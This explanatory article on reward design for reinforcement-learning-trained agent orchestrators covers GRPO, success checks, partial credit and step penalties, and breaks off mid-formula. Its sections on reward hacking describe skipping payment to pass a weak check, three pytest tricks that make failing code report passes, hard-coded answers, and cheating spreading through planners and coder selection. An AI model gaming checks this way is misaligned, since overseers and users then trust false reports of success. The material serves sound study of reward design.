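# Hand-designed reward terms for an agent orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning

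## What an orchestrator is and how a reward trains it

An agent orchestrator is a language model that manages other agents. It takes a task, splits it into parts, assigns the parts to sub-agents (usually other language models, sometimes plain tools such as a search engine), reads their results and decides when the work is done. In early systems, developers wrote the coordination rules by hand or put them into a prompt. Several research groups now train the orchestrator by reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts the same task many times, a formula gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely.

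Designers often write the reward formula by hand, as a weighted sum. A typical formula adds a reward for finishing the task and a smaller one for progress or for delegating, and subtracts a penalty for every step, every dollar spent or every mistake the user sees. Each component is a reward term, and the number that multiplies it is its weight. The sum stands in for what the designers want, their true objective, and most problems with hand-written rewards start where the two differ.

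### The loop

On each turn the orchestrator either delegates something or stops. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, give their orchestrator exactly these two actions, Delegate and Finish, and no way of touching the environment itself. Other designs also let it run a command or a search directly. (Ruan and colleagues trained their orchestrator to imitate expert runs and separately tuned its prompt, without reinforcement learning, so their results bear on the loop and tell us little about rewards.)

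In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator delegates by specifying a subgoal, the context the sub-agent will see, the tools it may use and a budget. The sub-agent works with those tools until it submits a result. The system adds the result to the orchestrator's record of the run, and the orchestrator chooses again. Each round covers more work in *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The orchestrator names an intermediate goal and plans the subtasks with their dependencies, and the system runs the independent ones in parallel before the next decision. The orchestrator need not be the strongest model in the system. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that can call GPT-5, among other models and tools, over at most 50 turns.

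The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) splits the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. As of 4 May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Runs ended when an outside check signalled completion or when they reached a step limit. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, have since made stopping one of the actions their orchestrator learns to choose. This matters for reward design because such an orchestrator can also learn to stop too soon.

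While the orchestrator trains, the sub-agents usually stay frozen, meaning that their parameters do not change. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model whose orchestrator learned by reinforcement learning, gives two reasons. First, the final result is a poor guide to which model should change, because a run can reach a correct answer even though a sub-agent made mistakes, or a wrong one even though most sub-agents did well. Second, training all the models at once tends to be unstable. The Kimi Team therefore treats whatever a sub-agent returns as an observation, like a web page or an error message, and updates only the orchestrator. The team also saves computing time by starting with small sub-agents and moving to larger ones later.

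Zhang calls this arrangement the cheapest and the most common in practice, but notes that a frozen sub-agent never improves. If a booking sub-agent fails one time in five whatever its instructions, the orchestrator loses reward for failures it did not cause. It can only learn to work around them by checking the result, trying again or calling something else.

### From a reward to an update

The terms below come from Liu and Xiong's version of the problem, which is about as simple as possible. The *state* is the information the orchestrator has, namely the task and a record of every call so far, including what each sub-agent read and returned. An *action* is either a call to a particular sub-agent with particular inputs or a decision to stop. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Here the policy is the language model, so training it means changing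 the model's parameters. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the request to the final answer.

The *return* is the sum of all the rewards in a rollout. In Liu and Xiong's setup, each call earns a small negative reward proportional to its price, and stopping earns a task reward between 0 and 1, so the return is the task reward minus the total price of the calls times a weight. Many formulations also include a *discount*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 is worth 9.32 if it arrives after seven steps and 8.26 after nineteen. A discount is therefore a mild penalty for slowness. Liu and Xiong use none, and without one a slow success is worth as much as a quick one unless the formula explicitly penalizes steps or calls.

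Something still has to turn returns into changes to the model. The usual method in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a single language model to do mathematics. GRPO runs the current model several times on the same task and compares the rollouts with one another. The comparison yields an *advantage* for each rollout:

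advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the model. In the basic version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Su and colleagues apply this formula unchanged to their orchestrator, with a whole multi-turn run in place of a single answer. When the sub-agents are frozen, only the tokens the orchestrator wrote count towards the update.

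Take four rollouts of one task and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. One succeeds and three fail. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. (This uses the form of the standard deviation written out in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one less, as some software does, would give 1.5 and −0.5.)

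GRPO computes each rollout's advantage relative to the other attempts at the same task, so adding 100 to all four rewards or multiplying them all by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this relative comparison is also why people who use GRPO often sample far more completions per prompt than they would with other methods. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Su and colleagues also discard any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1, reasoning that near-identical rollouts provide little signal.

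### Why a bare success signal is seldom enough

The main advantage of a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else is that it is hard to misunderstand. The first reason designers add other terms is that success can be rare. If an untrained orchestrator solves a task 5% of the time, all four rollouts will fail in about 81% of groups of four, and those groups contribute nothing to training. With 64 rollouts per group, the number DeepSeekMath used for each question, only about 4% of groups would fail entirely. But DeepSeekMath's samples were short written solutions from one model, whereas each of an orchestrator's rollouts may contain dozens of sub-agent runs, and Zhang finds that producing rollouts already takes up most of the training time. A term that distinguishes promising failures from hopeless ones seems to offer a way to learn from failed groups without producing more rollouts.

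The success signal also arrives late. An orchestrator can make seven sensible delegations and one bad one, fail, and receive the same negative advantage for all eight. Zhang argues informally that the signal for any single decision becomes harder to detect as runs get longer. Liu and colleagues say that two complete runs are hard to compare because they can differ in earlier decisions, later decisions, and luck in how the sub-agents behaved.

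Extra reward terms are only one answer to this. Liu and colleagues also go back to a decision in the middle of a run, keep everything before it fixed, and compare several alternatives generated from that point. Liu and Xiong think that judging decisions one at a time is part of the problem, since calling an extra sub-agent early may help only if a later call reads its output. Their method credits pairs of decisions as well as single ones, and its accuracy on two coding benchmarks fell by 7 to 17 points when they removed the pairs. This result, which comes from trained orchestrators, suggests that better comparisons can fix some problems that seem to need more reward terms.

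The remaining reason, which better comparisons cannot fix, is that a bare success signal carries no information about cost or conduct. A run that finds the answer with two cheap calls earns 1, and so does a run that finds it with forty expensive ones after sending the user three contradictory messages. When Su and colleagues prompted existing models to act as orchestrators, without training them to limit cost, GPT-5 passed most of its work to its smaller sibling GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relied heavily on GPT-5. Training on success alone would not discourage Qwen3-8B from making those expensive calls as long as the answers were correct.

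So designers add reward terms for the other things they want. Su and colleagues add terms for money, elapsed time and the user's preferences among tools. Liu and colleagues add one for cost and one for whether a plan is well formed and can run. The Kimi K2.5 formula gives reward for starting sub-agents and for the subtasks they finish. Teams choose different terms because each term addresses a particular concern, and each one gives the orchestrator another way to earn reward.

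### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers, including the weights, to show the effect of these terms. Any figure derived from it comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment.

A travel desk uses an orchestrator with three frozen sub-agents: one searches for flights and hotels, one makes bookings, and one sends messages to the traveller. The orchestrator may take at most 20 steps, where a step is one delegation or the final decision to stop. Its reward is:

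10 for success, plus 1 each time it reaches one of three milestones, minus 0.25 per step, minus 4 per visible error

The milestones are finding an option that fits the request, holding a reservation and sending the traveller the itinerary. The trip counts as a success if it passes an automatic check at the end of the run. A visible error is a mistake that reaches the traveller, such as a message with the wrong departure time.

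In an honest run, the orchestrator might ask for flights, get none that arrive in time, ask again with a nearby airport and find a match. It then asks for a hotel, has the booking sub-agent hold the reservation, and has the messaging sub-agent ask the traveller to approve it. After the traveller approves, it has the booking sub-agent pay, has the itinerary sent, and stops. The run takes eight steps, reaches three milestones and has no errors, so it earns 10 + 3 − 2 = 11.

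Suppose GRPO groups that run with three others. The four rewards have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 5.41, and GRPO uses these two values to calculate each run's advantage.

| Rollout | Milestones | Steps | Visible errors | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 1.39 |
| Slower success with one mistake | 3 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0.46 |
| Gives up early | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
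| Tries to the end and fails | 2 | 20 | 0 | −3 | −1.20 |

The reward ranks the two successes as a designer would hope. Its ranking of the two failures is more doubtful, because the orchestrator that quit scores higher than the one that kept trying and got further.

Now suppose that the task is hard and nobody succeeds. Three rollouts try to the end and earn −3 each, and one gives up early and earns 0. The mean is −2.25, the standard deviation is 1.30, and the early quitter gets an advantage of 1.73. That is more than the honest success got in the table, and exactly what the lone success got under the bare signal. The formula still values success at 10, but there is no success in this group to compare with, so the update pushes the model towards giving up. (The same division by the standard deviation affects how much each weight counts, which makes choosing weights harder than it looks.)

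*Reward hacking* means earning high reward without achieving the true objective. Many writers also call it *specification gaming*. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well, including shortcuts. The orchestrator that used all 20 steps and failed was not reward hacking, because it earned a low reward.

In the travel desk example, the orchestrator could exploit a final check that looks only for a reservation code and not for payment. If it skips the payment step, it still holds a reservation, sends the itinerary and gets the reward of 10 for success, but the reservation lapses overnight and the traveller has no seat. Because this run takes seven steps, its total reward is 11.25, which is 0.25 more than that of an honest run that includes payment. In a group of two honest and two hacked runs, the mean reward is 11.125 and the standard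 deviation is 0.125, so the hacked runs get an advantage of +1 and the honest runs get −1.

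## The success bonus

The success bonus is the reward an orchestrator earns when its finished task passes a check. During training, that check is the only definition of success. The travel desk's designers want the traveller to have a seat, but their formula gives 10 points for anything the check accepts, including a reservation that nobody has paid for. To understand a success bonus, a reader therefore needs to know what triggers it, including which bad runs would.

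### What common checks miss

The simplest check compares the final answer with a stored correct one. An exact match takes little compute and is predictable, but it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form ("3 May" instead of "May 3rd") and does not assess how the agent reached the answer. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from metadata. If a shortcut produces the stored answer, the agent still receives the full reward under an exact match. Sometimes the agent's own workspace contains the answers. *Chasing the Public Score* repeatedly pressed two coding agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to raise their score on a file that included the correct labels. Both exploited the labels within ten rounds.

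Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so a correct program can pass however the agent wrote it. But the tests have to run the agent's code, which the agent can exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied three ways of doing this in pytest, a common Python testing tool. The agent can write a program that exits with a success code before any test fails, write one that returns an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

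Hu and colleagues trained four open models with GRPO on hard programming problems. The reward was 4 for passing pytest with a complete block of reasoning, plus up to 1 for correct formatting. When the system prompt described the three tricks, the pass rate rose during training, but the pass rate on a stricter test stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. These were single coding agents that already knew about the tricks, so the result shows how strongly a flawed check rewards a known exploit. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly a model would discover one unaided.

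The stricter test runs the program in a separate process without pytest and compares the outputs as text, which blocks all three tricks. A program with the expected answers hard-coded can still pass. In a second experiment, where the models learned about the test environment from synthetic documents instead of the prompt, hard-coding accounted for most of the Qwen models' passes on the stricter test.

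A unit test can also be wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes tasks with a deliberately faulty test and an instruction not to bypass it. An honest agent either solves the real problem and fails the test, or gives up and reports the fault. The system marks a submission as accepted if it passes the visible tests, so a success bonus tied to that label would reward only the agents that cheat.

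For tasks that change something in the world, a check can compare the final state of a database with the state a correct run would leave. This would catch the travel desk's unpaid reservation, because the payment record would be missing. It would miss anything the database does not record, such as the wording of a message, and anything that goes wrong later. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks, notes that exploits such as a temporary recovery in place of a durable fix can pass its checks. In an earlier version of one task, a flaw in the environment let an agent run its own code on the grading machine.

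A language-model judge can recognize a correct answer in any wording and detect when a program is cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes it easy for coding agents to hard-code answers or edit the tests, found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting this in unambiguous cases. Adding tests that the agents had not seen improved detection only slightly.

But other information can sway a judge. When Hu and colleagues asked models to accept or reject code, most accepted more hacks when they were also told that the automated tests had passed. Even the models that accepted few or no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Those rejections also matter in training, because a good run with a reward of zero gets a negative advantage whenever another run in its group succeeds.

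### ToolOrchestra's test

Su and colleagues combine several checks. They used language models to generate a little over 4,000 training tasks in ten domains, one of them travel. Each task comes with a correct sequence of function calls and a piece of information that the run must communicate. A run succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

- The database ends up with the same contents as it would after the correct function calls.
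- The run mentions the required information.
- The run operates on every database entry that the correct sequence operates on.

The second condition covers a gap in the first. An orchestrator that books the right flight and never tells the traveller when it leaves would pass a database comparison and fail this test. The third is useful when the right entries do not change. If a traveller asks whether a ticket is refundable and the answer is no, the database looks the same whether or not the orchestrator looked the ticket up. (This assumes that reading an entry counts as operating on it.)

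Some bad runs would still pass, because the second condition, as Su and colleagues state it, requires the run to mention the right information but does not forbid wrong information. A run that sent a traveller one message with the correct departure time and another with the wrong one would count as a success. Designers who want to discourage this need a separate penalty for errors the user sees.

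Su and colleagues also dropped any task whose supposedly correct function calls produced an error, any that language models failed to solve in eight attempts, and any that an agent could solve without taking an action. Tasks of the last kind would have rewarded the orchestrator for doing nothing. Dropping unsolved tasks removes some that have broken checks. It also makes success more common, which reduces the need for other reward terms.

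For questions with a short answer, such as a name or date, Su and colleagues use GPT-5 as the judge because it can handle differences in wording. GPT-5 is also one of the models that the orchestrator can call during training. If the judge favored answers in its own style, the orchestrator could get more reward by sending work to GPT-5. This risk is probably small when the judge only compares a short answer with a known correct one, and it would be larger for open-ended reports. The trained orchestrator called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task, while Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, called it 6.0 times. This is some evidence against a strong bias toward GPT-5, but the reward also penalized expensive calls, which would have hidden a weak bias.

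### Earning the bonus through other agents

Delegation widens the gap between the check and the true objective, because the orchestrator earns the bonus for work it did not do and may not have inspected. When a single agent earns the bonus by cheating, training makes it more likely to cheat again. When a frozen sub-agent cheats, training leaves the sub-agent unchanged but alters how often the orchestrator calls it and what instructions it sends.

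Suppose the travel desk has two booking sub-agents. The first makes real bookings and succeeds 80% of the time. The second always writes a plausible reservation code into the record without contacting the airline. If the check only tests whether a code is present, calling the first sub-agent earns an average bonus of 8 and calling the second earns 10. Training would therefore favour calling the second, even if the orchestrator could not tell why it scored higher. A person who read only the orchestrator's messages would see ordinary requests to book a flight.

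The orchestrator may also be less capable than the agents whose work it accepts, as Su and colleagues' orchestrator is. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. If so, a small orchestrator is unlikely to catch a strong sub-agent that cheats.

Instructions can spread cheating too. Hu and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat as a coder and had it write plans for thirteen other models, none of which had gone through that training. About 68% of its plans proposed a configuration file that falsifies the test results. When the coders had one attempt at each of 163 problems, they submitted a confirmed hack on between 0.2% and 16% of them, depending on the model. A confirmed hack contains one of the three tricks, passes pytest and fails the stricter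 test. With up to 16 attempts, and a planner that revised its plan after each failure, the range rose to between 2% and 41%. With a planner that had not learned to cheat, the rate never went above 1%. The cheating planner's role is close to an orchestrator's, but it was trained to write code and was not rewarded for delegating.

Combining results carries a similar risk. Hu and colleagues gave an aggregator, a model that writes the team's final answer, one candidate program from a cheating coder and three from clean coders, along with their pytest results. When the cheating coder's program and at least one clean program passed, the final answer was a confirmed hack less than 1% of the time. When only the cheating coder's program passed, four of the fourteen aggregator models delivered no hacks, while Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 43% of cases with one of the two cheating coders.

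Hard tasks are therefore the most vulnerable to reward hacking. GRPO makes the problem worse because, when the rest of the group fails, a rollout that earns the success bonus by cheating gets the same large advantage as it would for actually solving the task.

### Do orchestrators choose coders that cheat?

Hu and colleagues tested this directly. For each programming task, an orchestrator chose one of four coders, identified only by anonymous labels. One was a source agent, a coder that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The other three, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were clean. The orchestrator's instructions were to solve as many tasks correctly as possible and to prefer a cheaper coder when that coder was good enough.

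The experimenters used two source agents in separate runs. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly used the configuration file. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly made the program exit early. Each source agent had a stated cost of 2 per call, while the clean coders had invented costs of 1, 4 and 8. Every coder also had a stated size.

Before each choice, the orchestrator saw a scoreboard with every coder's number of selections, pass rate under pytest, cumulative cost and earlier submissions. Orchestrators built on closed models saw all the earlier submissions, and those built on open models saw the latest six from each coder. Only the chosen coder then attempted the task, and its result went onto the scoreboard. The orchestrators could therefore read code that contained the tricks, but the scoreboard's pass rates counted hacks as successes.

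In the matched control, the experimenters replaced the source agent with the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model. They kept the label, stated size, stated cost and other three coders the same. Because the replacement was just as cheap, this controlled for the possibility that an orchestrator picked the source agent simply for its low cost.

Several orchestrators, but not all, chose the source agent more often than they chose its clean replacement. Hu and colleagues plot the selection rates with one point per random seed and a mean. They give no percentages in the text, where "several" is the most precise description of the result.

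In a second control, every mention of size and cost was removed, and the orchestrator was told only to maximize the number of correctly solved tasks. Each coder was called once in the first four rounds to give it a track record, and the reported rates exclude those rounds. Over five random seeds, several orchestrators still chose the source agent substantially more often than its clean replacement, so the preference does not depend on information about size or cost. The most likely explanation is the source agent's pass record, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the record from that of the submitted code.

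These orchestrators were existing models following a prompt, and none was trained for the task with a success bonus or otherwise. The study shows that a misleading pass record can attract work even without training. It is fairly safe to infer from the reward formula that training on the same pass signal would strengthen the preference, because the signal that misled these orchestrators would then also be their reward.

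The source agents were also somewhat artificial, because before reinforcement learning Hu and colleagues had trained them on synthetic documents about the test environment, to imitate a model that had come across such facts earlier. As a defence, Hu and colleagues recommend checking final submissions with a second evaluator that does not share the weaknesses of the one used for the reward. For an orchestrator, that means running the second evaluator on the sub-agents' output, because the orchestrator's own messages may contain nothing suspicious.

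### All or nothing, or partial credit

A success bonus can be all or nothing, or it can pay part of the amount for part of the result. Partial credit gives the orchestrator something to learn from on tasks it never fully solves. It also puts a price on stopping halfway. (Credit paid during a run is a progress reward, which has problems of its own.)

Suppose the traveller needs a flight and a hotel. Trying for both succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing, because the fare expires during the hotel search. Booking the flight alone works 95% of the time. If only the full trip earns the 10 points, trying for both is worth 4 on average and booking the flight alone is worth 0. If the flight alone earns 5, trying for both is still worth 4, but booking the flight and stopping is now worth 4.75. The best policy is to send the traveller to a city with nowhere to sleep. (These numbers are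 invented, and they ignore the other reward terms.)

More generally, let *c* be the partial credit as a fraction of the full bonus, *p* the chance that a full attempt succeeds, *s* the chance that a failed full attempt still leaves the half-result, and *r* the chance of getting the half-result by aiming only for that. A full attempt is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*sc*, and aiming for the half-result is worth *rc*. As long as *r* is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*, the full attempt is better when:

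*c* < *p* ÷ (*r* − (1 − *p*)*s*)

In the example, *s* is 0, so the flight can earn up to about 4.2 points before stopping becomes the better choice. If half of the failed attempts still left the traveller with a flight, the limit would be about 6.2. If trying for the hotel never put the flight at risk, no credit below the full 10 would make stopping worthwhile. But if a full attempt succeeded only 10% of the time and failed attempts left nothing, the limit would fall to about 1.1. So the safe amount of partial credit is smallest on hard tasks, where partial credit is most useful.

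A small credit can cause trouble even when it leaves the best policy unchanged, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. The table shows the advantages for two groups of four rollouts.

| Group | Credit for a half-result | Full success | Each half-result | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 half-result, 3 failures | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 half-result, 3 failures | 2 | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |
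| 1 half-result, 3 failures | 5 | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 full success, 2 half-results, 1 failure | 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 full success, 2 half-results, 1 failure | 2 | 1.69 | −0.39 | −0.91 |
| 1 full success, 2 half-results, 1 failure | 5 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

When no attempt in a group succeeds fully, a credit of 2 for the half-result pushes the model towards it exactly as hard as a credit of 5 would. The size of the credit matters only when the group includes a full success. An orchestrator that rarely succeeds fully could therefore learn to stop at the flight and seldom try for the hotel, even though trying would earn more on average.

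It also matters which part of the task earns credit. If a designer gave a third of the bonus for each condition in Su and colleagues' test, the easiest condition to meet might be mentioning the required information. An orchestrator could then send the traveller an itinerary, book nothing and still receive a third of the bonus. Su and colleagues avoid this by giving the bonus only when all three conditions are met.

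*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit only for correct format. The Conductor is a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator that writes its whole plan of up to five steps at once. Each step names a sub-agent, gives it an instruction and lists the earlier results it may read. A plan that the software cannot parse earns 0, one that runs but produces a wrong answer earns 0.5, and one that produces the correct answer earns 1.

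The middle value is positive, unlike in the general recipe for training reasoning models that Nielsen and colleagues also describe, where malformed outputs earn −1, wrong answers −0.5 and correct answers 1. Under GRPO, the spacing between the values makes a difference, but the sign does not. In a group with one correct plan, two wrong ones and one malformed one, each wrong plan gets an advantage of 0 under the Conductor's values and −0.33 under the general recipe's.

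The half-point is fairly safe partial credit. Trying for the right answer should not make a plan much harder to parse, so the orchestrator has little incentive to produce well-formed but wrong plans instead. The credit also stops affecting training, with no need to adjust the reward, once every plan in a group parses, because rewards of 0.5 and 1 then give the same advantages as 0 and 1.

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems for 200 updates. It averaged 77.3 across seven benchmarks, against 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single model in their comparison. In a separate comparison with other multi-agent methods, its plans averaged three steps, although the reward did not penalise extra steps. So an orchestrator can learn to coordinate well from a success bonus and a formatting credit alone. But the Conductor had strong sub-agents, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude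 Sonnet 4, and Nielsen and colleagues say these spared it the difficulty small models usually have in finding successful runs to learn from.

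## Step penalties and cost terms

The Conductor could plan at most five steps, so it had little room for waste. An orchestrator with a higher limit can repeat a search that already worked or call the most expensive model to check a date, and a reward for success alone is no smaller when it does. A step penalty reduces the reward according to what the orchestrator uses. Designers have to choose a unit for measuring that use, and every unit leaves some kind of use unpenalized.

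### What the charge counts

The travel desk's reward subtracts 0.25 for each orchestrator step. In the honest run, the orchestrator used three of its eight steps to search. It could have sent the search sub-agent a single request for flights from every reachable airport and for all hotels near the destination. That would have saved two steps and raised the reward by 0.5, even if the sub-agent ran sixty queries instead of three. A single large request is sometimes the better plan, but the orchestrator gets the extra 0.5 even when it is the worse one.

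| Unit of the charge | What stays free |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator turn | All work inside sub-agents, and extra calls made in the same turn |
| Sub-agent call | The length of the call and the price of the model that handles it |
| Token | Price differences between models, fees for tools, waiting time |
| Dollar | Waiting time, and any work missing from the bill |
| Second of elapsed time | Extra sub-agents that run in parallel |

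Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, ran into the first two gaps while training a single agent that works in a terminal. They define a round as one model response plus all the tool calls it requests, so ten calls in one response still count as one round. Counting tool calls would not fix this, because the agent can pack several operations into one long command. Their alternative adds up the time that every model call and tool call takes, including calls that run in parallel. Because that time depends on how busy the servers are as well as on the agent, they cap the time counted for any one call. The cap leaves another gap, because a call that has reached it can keep running without adding to the penalty.

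Elapsed time, measured from start to finish, works differently. Ten searches in parallel take only as long as the slowest, so nine of them may add nothing to the charge. (The critical steps in *Kimi K2.5*, which count only the longest branch of parallel work, have this property by design.)

A plain token count ignores the fact that a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator that writes a complete plan for a team of agents, and weights each agent's tokens by the size of its model: 0.5 for 7 billion parameters, 1 for 14 billion and 2 for 32 billion. It counts input tokens as well as output tokens, so passing one agent's long report to three others increases the penalty. A separate, smaller penalty covers the number of agents, the number of links between them and the depth of the plan.

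*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its cost term on the price of each call. Its orchestrator splits a task into subtasks and chooses a model and a type of action for each one, from a pool of nine commercial models whose prices differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The cost term includes the calls to those models but not the orchestrator's own tokens, so answering a question directly costs nothing. That suits simple questions, as Cui and colleagues intended, but it also gives the orchestrator a small incentive to answer harder ones without delegating.

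### The quitting rule

Whatever the unit, a charge affects when the orchestrator gives up. Let *S* be the success bonus, *c* the charge per step, *k* the number of further steps that success would take, and *p* the chance that those steps succeed. If the orchestrator continues, it pays *ck* and earns *S* with probability *p*, so it expects to gain *pS* − *ck*. If it stops now, it gains nothing more. Continuing pays only when:

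*p* > *ck* ÷ *S*

The steps already taken do not appear in the rule, because the orchestrator has paid for them either way.

With 12 steps to go at the travel desk, the threshold is 0.25 × 12 ÷ 10, or 30%, so an orchestrator that estimates a 25% chance of success does better to stop. If the penalty were 1 per step, the threshold would be 120%, and the orchestrator would do better to stop even if success were certain, because the remaining steps would incur a penalty of 12 for a reward of 10.

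Two assumptions make this version of the rule severe. It ignores the milestones, and one milestone that the orchestrator is sure to reach would lower the threshold from 30% to 20%. It also assumes that the orchestrator can't recognize a failing run until the end. If failure always became obvious after four steps, the orchestrator could stop there, and continuing would raise the expected reward at any chance of success above 12.5%. A step penalty therefore discourages continuing most on tasks where the outcome is unclear until the last step.

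Quitting is sometimes correct. If 12 more steps really cost the company 30% of what a completed trip is worth, the orchestrator should stop when its chance of success is below 30%. But picking *c* just to discourage waste is a problem, because *c* also determines which tasks the orchestrator abandons. It abandons hard tasks first, since they need more steps and are less likely to succeed.

The rule describes the best policy, but GRPO can push an orchestrator towards quitting even where the best policy would continue. When every rollout in a group fails without reaching a milestone, the rewards differ only through the step penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. Suppose that one rollout fails after 4 steps and three fail after 20. The 4-step rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the penalty is 0.25 or 0.0025 per step, even though at 0.0025 the threshold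 for a run with 12 steps to go falls to 0.3% and the best policy almost never quits.

Su and colleagues' filter on near-identical rewards would help here by discarding the group with the smaller penalty, where the standard deviation is only 0.017. Another option is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the Kimi Team and Normann and colleagues do. A smaller penalty then has a smaller effect on the policy update.

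### Discounting as a hidden charge

A discount in the formula acts as a step penalty even if the designer leaves out an explicit one. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 10 that is 12 steps away loses an average of about 0.095 per step. With γ at 0.95, it loses about 0.38 per step, which is more than the travel desk's explicit step penalty.

Unlike a step penalty, a discount shrinks a reward the orchestrator has yet to earn, and a failed run has no bonus to shrink. A discount alone therefore never makes quitting better than continuing, because a small chance of a distant bonus is still worth more than nothing. But it does favour a quick, modest reward over a slow, large one, which makes partial credit more tempting. When a step penalty also applies, the early penalties count almost in full while the final bonus shrinks. At γ = 0.99, this raises the travel desk's threshold from 30% to about 32%.

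Cui and colleagues' method combines a discount of this kind with a cost term. It gives each turn a share of the final reward, multiplied by γ once for every later turn, and compares this value with the value for the same turn in other attempts at the task. For any γ below 1, the first turn of a six-turn success receives less than the first turn of a three-turn success with the same cost. Because the discount counts only turns, it doesn't account for work inside the sub-agents, a gap it shares with every per-turn penalty.

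### Cheap wrong answers and refusal to delegate

A step penalty can lead an orchestrator to skip the work that makes an answer reliable and submit what it has. A step that raises the chance of success by Δ is worth taking only if Δ*S* is greater than the step's penalty. At the travel desk, an extra step to check the departure time has to raise the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the penalty were 1 per step, the check would have to add more than 10 points, and few checks do that when most bookings are already right. A run that skips such checks still looks complete, so a wrong answer is harder to spot in a log than an early exit.

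The same calculation applies to delegation. Suppose an orchestrator answers a question correctly 60% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a specialist sub-agent. If the bonus for a correct answer is 10, delegating adds 3 points of expected reward. If the penalty for the call is more than 3, the orchestrator maximizes its expected reward by answering alone, even though it will be wrong 40% of the time.

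*Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course report by Srinivasan, shows this on a very small scale. Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters on synthetic tasks, with no language model. On each task the network could think, use a calculator, look up a fact or answer. It nearly always succeeded with the right tool, but without it the success rate was 90% on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and Srinivasan varied the penalty per tool call.

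| Charge per call | Calls per easy task | Calls per medium task | Calls per hard task | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 97.5% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 92.5% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 72.7% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.5% |

The agent stopped calling tools at roughly the point where the penalty outweighed the benefit. On easy tasks, a tool added about 0.1 to the chance of success, and the agent had stopped making calls by the time the penalty reached 0.10 per call. The intermediate call rates fit this pattern too. About three tasks in ten needed two tools. At a penalty of 0.30 per call, two calls lost 0.60 in reward, more than the 0.5 they added on a medium task, while a single call was still worth making. That predicts about 0.7 calls per medium task, and the agent made 0.71.

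Srinivasan found the best balance at a penalty of 0.10 per call, but the score used to judge the balance also subtracted 0.1 per call, which largely determined the result. In a version where every task needed exactly one tool call, the penalty had no effect up to 0.50, and at 1.00 the agent stopped calling tools. The experiment confirms the arithmetic in a setting where the designer fixed the value of every call. With real sub-agents, the orchestrator has to learn that value from noisy results. If it wrongly stops delegating, its rollouts no longer include the delegated runs that training would need to correct the mistake.

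### Charging only the runs that succeed

The usual fix for cheap failures is gating, which means applying a secondary term only if the task succeeded. Su and colleagues gate their cost terms, and so do Cui and colleagues, whose reward is:

reward = *b* × [(1 − α) + α(1 − *ĉ*)] + (1 − *b*) × *F*

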